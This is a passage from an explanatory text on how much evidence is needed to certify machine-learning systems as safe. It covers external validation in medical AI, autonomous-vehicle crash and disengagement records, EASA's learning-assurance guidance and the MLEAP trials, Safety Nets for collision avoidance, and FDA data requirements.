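Tests on outside data have been uncommon. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2019) looked at 516 studies of AI for diagnosis from medical images and found such tests in 31 (6%). Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) reviewed 86 deep-learning algorithms for radiology that had been tested on outside data. Performance fell for 70 of them, and for 21 it fell by at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Developers who seek an outside test may be more careful than those who don't, so the typical drop could be larger.

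### Failures missing from the record

An operating record contains only what somebody notices and reports. If the maintenance firm's inspectors check only the photographs the detector flags, they will find its false alarms but none of the dents it missed. To estimate the miss rate, they would have to inspect a random sample of the panels it passed.

US companies must report their driverless cars' crashes but not their mileage. IIHS found that only Waymo publishes its mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. The crash reports also mix serious crashes with trivial ones. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, IIHS judged that a typical driver would have reported only 22% to the police. Other researchers might have classified the crashes differently and arrived at a different percentage.

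Some logs record that a failure happened but not what kind it was. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either lets a car carry on or intervenes. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed hazards, which a coarser log would record only as four failures. Salako and Muhammad prove that even assessors who try to use such a log cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

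If the monitor brakes and no collision follows, it can be hard to tell whether the hazard was real. Analysts have to reconstruct what the car would have met without braking, and their answer depends on the model they use.

Because near misses are more common than crashes, one could try to extrapolate from them, as researchers do with rare failures of language models. For cars under test, the event usually proposed for this is the disengagement, when a human safety driver takes over. Zhao and colleagues argue that its frequency is a poor measure of safety. Nervous drivers take over needlessly, and inattentive ones miss real hazards. Drivers may also pay less attention as the software improves, so disengagements could become rarer partly because drivers notice fewer problems. Rewarding companies for a low count would also encourage them to reduce disengagements rather than make the cars safer.

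The most serious limit of operating records is that people are harmed before the evidence is available. Kalra and Paddock need 96 deaths to estimate a reasonably precise rate, and a dangerous fleet would reach that number sooner than a safe one. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues to limit this risk by expanding operation in stages, each no longer than the distance that the record so far can support. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the early stages would be small for an observer with no prior evidence. A fleet would need to have driven 19 million miles without a death to have a 95% chance of driving the next million without one.

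## Certification trials and official guidance

A regulator has to decide whether a system is safe enough before it has an operating record. The company seeking approval (the applicant) presents its evidence, and the regulator judges whether it is sufficient. A few companies have rehearsed parts of this process with learned systems for aviation. Their trials use real industrial tasks, so they can expose problems that never arise in classifying handwritten digits.

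### The European learning-assurance process

Aviation engineers usually draw development as a V. Down the left side they break the requirements for the aircraft into requirements for each system and part, and up the right side they test the parts, the systems and finally the whole. For learned components, EASA turns the V into a W by adding a second descent and climb. The applicant specifies the data, collects and checks them, trains the model and verifies it, then converts it into the form that will run in service and verifies it again. EASA calls this learning assurance and divides it into numbered objectives, including these:

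| Objective | What the applicant has to do |
|---|---|
| DA-04 | State how complete and representative the data must be, and how independent the training and test sets |
| DM-07 | Check the data against those requirements |
| LM-04 | Give numerical bounds on how well the model generalizes to new inputs |
| LM-16 | Confirm that the performance tests covered all pairs of parameters in the operational design domain |
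| DM-08 | Confirm that the test set covers the whole domain with the "necessary level of completeness and representativeness" |

EASA doesn't quantify the "necessary level". To check completeness, it suggests dividing the domain into boxes, one for each combination of parameter ranges, and counting the examples in each. It adds that most cases will need several methods and a lot of expert judgement.

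To be representative, data must be drawn independently and from the right distribution, as the error bounds assume. EASA suggests goodness-of-fit tests for simple parameters such as altitude or time of day, but warns that these may be too shallow for images, because nobody can list every possible background. It also tells applicants to set the requirements for a technique before choosing one, so that they don't justify a convenient choice afterwards.

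For safety-related uses, the rule on independence requires only that the test set share no data point with the training set. If the maintenance firm had ten photographs of one dent, it could put five in each set and still comply with the letter of the rule, although the test would then partly measure the detector's memorization of that dent. For less critical uses, EASA would even consider allowing some of the same data in both sets, which would invalidate the binomial bound.

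Covering all pairs of parameters can also take more data than the firm has. Suppose it wants to show an error rate below 5% for every combination of light (day or night) and panel (sound, dented or burned), with 95% confidence in each result. Each of the six combinations needs 59 error-free photographs, or 354 in all, but the firm has only 300.

The generalization objective is the hardest to meet with a large network. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that EASA requires quantifiable bounds, though it concedes that these are usually too loose for large networks. The latest draft of the guidance splits this objective in two.

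Where data are missing, EASA allows applicants to add synthetic data and altered copies of existing images, such as rotated or cropped ones. Rotating the firm's daytime photographs would give it more images but none taken at night. EASA prefers real data for the test set, supplemented by synthetic data for conditions such as those at the edge of what an aircraft can do. It also wants applicants to write requirements for detecting unfamiliar inputs and to include such inputs in their robustness tests.

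How much of this applies depends on how people use the output. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposes that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. The firm might therefore avoid most of the work by still having an inspector examine every panel. But the exemption would make sense only if the inspectors looked as carefully as before, and EASA has warned that they may not.

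### Where the rules stand in late 2026

These objectives are non-binding guidance. EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The rules are meant to bring aviation into line with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, and they cover systems that assist or cooperate with people. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the public comment period closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

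In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its guidance and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and advanced automation, in which the human user may not be present.

Industry is also writing a standard for showing compliance, known as ARP6983 and ED-324. SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, formed a joint committee in 2019 to write it. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August and September 2025, when SAE International & EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish in June 2026. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The companion document on use cases has slipped from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027, so applicants may have the standard for some time before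 they have worked examples.

Companies can still seek approval under existing standards for less critical functions. Aviation grades each function by the worst effect its failure could have, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). Christensen and colleagues cite work that fitted learned systems, including a classifier for runway signs, into conventional processes up to level C. They conclude that conventional verification and validation methods are not sufficient for levels A and B.

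### Three industrial systems in the MLEAP project

The largest public trial of these objectives so far is MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), a two-year project that ended in May 2024. EASA managed it with European research money. As EASA (2024) announced, the work was done by Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. They chose three tasks:

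| Task | Data | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing air-traffic controllers' instructions | Recordings in several accents, with transcripts | 10% word error rate |
| Finding damage on aircraft in service | Images of damage, including dents and lightning strikes | 95% accuracy |
| Keeping drones away from other aircraft | Tables that list the correct advice for each situation | Complete agreement with the tables |

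The first two targets are hard to interpret as safety requirements. The word error rate is the number of words the system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. If a system gets one word in ten wrong, and the errors fall at random, it transcribes only 53% of six-word instructions perfectly. The measure also gives every word equal weight, so hearing "left" as "right" counts no more than missing a "please".

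The 95% target for damage inspection does not specify how an applicant would demonstrate it. The invented firm's detector was right on 97% of 300 photographs, but the upper bound on its error rate was 5.2%, so the firm couldn't claim 95% accuracy with 95% confidence. It could have made that claim if the detector had made one fewer mistake. Either way, the detector would miss a fifth of the damaged panels in the test.

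**Completeness and representativeness.** The MLEAP team reviewed more than 80 publications and tools for judging data and tried the most promising ones first on toy data sets, then on larger data sets they knew well, and finally on the aviation data. One method, principal component analysis, plots the examples along the two or three directions in which they vary most. Clusters or empty areas in the plot may indicate a gap in the data. Another method uses entropy, a measure of how varied or unpredictable the content is, to find complex regions that may need more examples. A third compares two sets of examples, such as training and test, to see whether one resembles the other.

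None of these methods measured completeness or representativeness directly. The team had identified more than 15 factors that affect the two properties, including how engineers define the operational design domain and other aspects of data quality. According to EASA's summary of the project, no tool could isolate even some of these factors. An empty area in a plot might represent a condition nobody had recorded or one that cannot occur, and only an expert could tell which. The methods gave useful information about tables and images, but not about numerical representations of speech. The team still considered the results encouraging and rejected few methods outright, but concluded that no single method was enough.

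The team first computed bounds on the gap between training and true error for miniature models on small data sets, then for the aviation models. The bounds were precise enough to be informative for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. Some bounds based on the size of a network's weights were worse for networks that generalized better. The team also tried two ways of correcting for unbalanced data in the collision-avoidance task, and neither clearly improved generalization.

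This agrees with the theory of bounds that rely on training data. The exact binomial bound from a separate test set would still work for a deep network. The MLEAP team recommended supplementing generalization bounds with statistical tests, simulations and conformal prediction.

**Robustness.** Except in systems with few inputs, formal verification could prove only local properties, such as that small changes to one particular input leave the answer unchanged. The team therefore advised combining formal proofs with statistical tests.

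MLEAP is better evidence about whether the methods are practical than about whether they make systems safe. Its tasks were realistic, but there were only three, and the participants chose them. Some of the data and models came from Airbus's own projects, and EASA states that the public report omits confidential details, which makes the results harder for outsiders to check. None of the systems received a certificate as part of the project, so nobody can compare the evidence with a later safety record. The findings went into EASA's guidance and will inform its rules and the joint standard, so if those documents recommend the same methods, they won't independently confirm that the methods work.

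### A system whose every listed input can be checked

The collision-avoidance task differs from the other two because engineers already have the right answers, in a table that gives the correct advice for each combination of distance, angle, time and other variables. The neural network is meant to compress this table. Even a much reduced version for drones takes up more than 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight-management computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

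Christensen and colleagues exploit this in a design called a Safety Net:

1. They train a network to reproduce the table.
2. They run it on every entry and record the ones it gets wrong.
3. They store the correct answers for those entries in a second, smaller table.
4. In use, the system looks in the small table first and asks the network only if the input is not there.

In the best designs, the network reproduced at least 97% of the entries. The small table corrected the rest, so the network and table together matched the original at every listed point. Together they were almost a thousand times smaller than the original for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones. The method needs no test set or confidence level because it checks every entry instead of a sample.

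The guarantee covers only the listed points, and the network might give different advice in a real encounter that falls between them. An earlier version of the design used formal verification to cover whole regions between points, but only for a reduced problem with fixed speeds and a single time value. Even that problem had 304,000 regions. Christensen and colleagues also worked with simplified tables, up to 10,000 times smaller than those of the full systems. The design also reproduces any mistake in the original table.

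For the maintenance firm, the method offers little help, because nobody can list every possible photograph of a panel along with its correct label.

### Small samples of flight data

EASA also worked with the equipment maker Collins Aerospace on ForMuLA, a 2023 study of a neural network that predicts how long mechanical bearings can run before they need replacing (their remaining useful life). The study was mainly about formal verification, but it also used goodness-of-fit tests to check whether the flight data had the distribution expected in operation.

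Small samples make such a test unreliable. Suppose half of all flights should be short, but 70% of the flights in the source of the data are short. With a sample of 20 flights, a chi-squared test at the usual 5% level would miss this difference 58% of the time, so a pass would be weak evidence that the data were representative. Dividing the 20 flights into ten ranges of duration would make the test even less reliable, because each range would have an expected count of two, and statisticians usually want at least five.

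Recording more readings from the same flights doesn't solve the problem, because the test would treat the readings as independent and could reject good data over a harmless peculiarity of a few flights. Large data sets create the opposite problem. Stefani and colleagues found that the test rejected data over differences too small to matter. An applicant would do better to state the largest acceptable difference and report a confidence interval for the actual one. With 20 flights, the interval would be wide, and the regulator could see that the data had not established whether the difference was acceptable.

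### The National Academies and medical devices

The US National Academies' 2025 report on safety-critical machine learning sets out a research agenda, not an approval procedure, and its topics include data requirements, the detection of novel inputs and testing. Two of the gaps it describes directly affect certification: formal methods do not scale to large networks, and machine-learning researchers accept error rates far above those that safety engineers need. The report is an expert committee's judgement, so it is weaker evidence about any particular method than a trial would be. But MLEAP's results support it, because the team tried many of the available tools and still had to rely on experts.

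Medical regulators have also faced scarce data, because few patients may have a given disease and even fewer may belong to some patient groups. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. One principle is that the data should sufficiently represent the intended patients in characteristics such as age and sex, with a sample of adequate size. As in aviation, the regulators did not define "adequate" numerically.

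The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that makers report performance for relevant groups of patients, with confidence intervals, so that wide intervals show the uncertainty in small groups' results. Meeting a target in every group can be expensive. To show with 95% confidence that a model misses fewer than 5% of cases, a maker needs at least 59 patients who have the disease. Doing this for four subgroups takes at least 236. If 1% of patients have the disease, finding that many by random recruitment would take about 23,600 people. Makers can instead enrol patients already known to have the disease, but their cases may be easier to recognize than those doctors see in practice.

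The draft also encourages makers to plan how to monitor performance after release. The FDA can approve certain changes to a model in advance. The maker describes the planned changes, the tests each new version must pass and the risks involved, and can then update the model within those limits without a new application. This deals with retraining more directly than a rule that validation must start over for every new version, but each version still needs fresh test data.

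Monitoring after release can also compensate for a small pre-release sample, but only if hospitals follow up some of the patients a model classified as healthy.

### Should the rules fix a number?

Regulators in both fields leave applicants to propose how much data is enough and to defend their choice. A fixed number would make planning easier, because a small firm can't budget for photographs without knowing how many the authority will accept. Without a fixed number, two firms with similar detectors could also face different demands from different reviewers, and an applicant could collect whatever data was convenient and then argue that it was enough.

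The main objection to requiring a fixed number of tests is that the right number depends on the claim, and can range from 59 error-free tests to three billion. Three thousand test photographs would be too many for a tool that only decides which panels an inspector looks at first, and far too few for a flight-control system. Applicants could also meet such a requirement with whatever data are easiest to collect, such as 3,000 daytime photographs of ten panels.

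A minimum for completeness would be even easier to manipulate. Suppose the rules required examples in 90% of the boxes that make up the operational design domain. If five parameters are divided into four ranges each, there are 1,024 boxes, and the firm's 2,000 training photographs might fill most of them. With ten ranges each, there are 100,000 boxes, and the same photographs could fill at most 2%. The firm would therefore have an incentive to choose wide ranges. The regulator could also fix the ranges, but it would have to do so for each kind of system, which is close to the case-by-case judgement that EASA already relies on.

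It would be more sensible to fix the claim first and then work out how many test cases it requires. For each condition that matters, the regulator could set a maximum error rate and a level of confidence, according to how much harm a mistake could do. If the limit on missed damage were 10% with 95% confidence, the firm would need to test 29 damaged panels with no misses, or 46 with at most one. It would have to choose between these plans before testing. Its present result, six misses among 30 damaged panels, would fail.

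This approach works for error rates but doesn't determine which conditions belong on the list. EASA would have subject-matter experts review whether the domain's parameters are correct and complete. Those experts would have to realize, without supporting data, that the brand of paint might matter.
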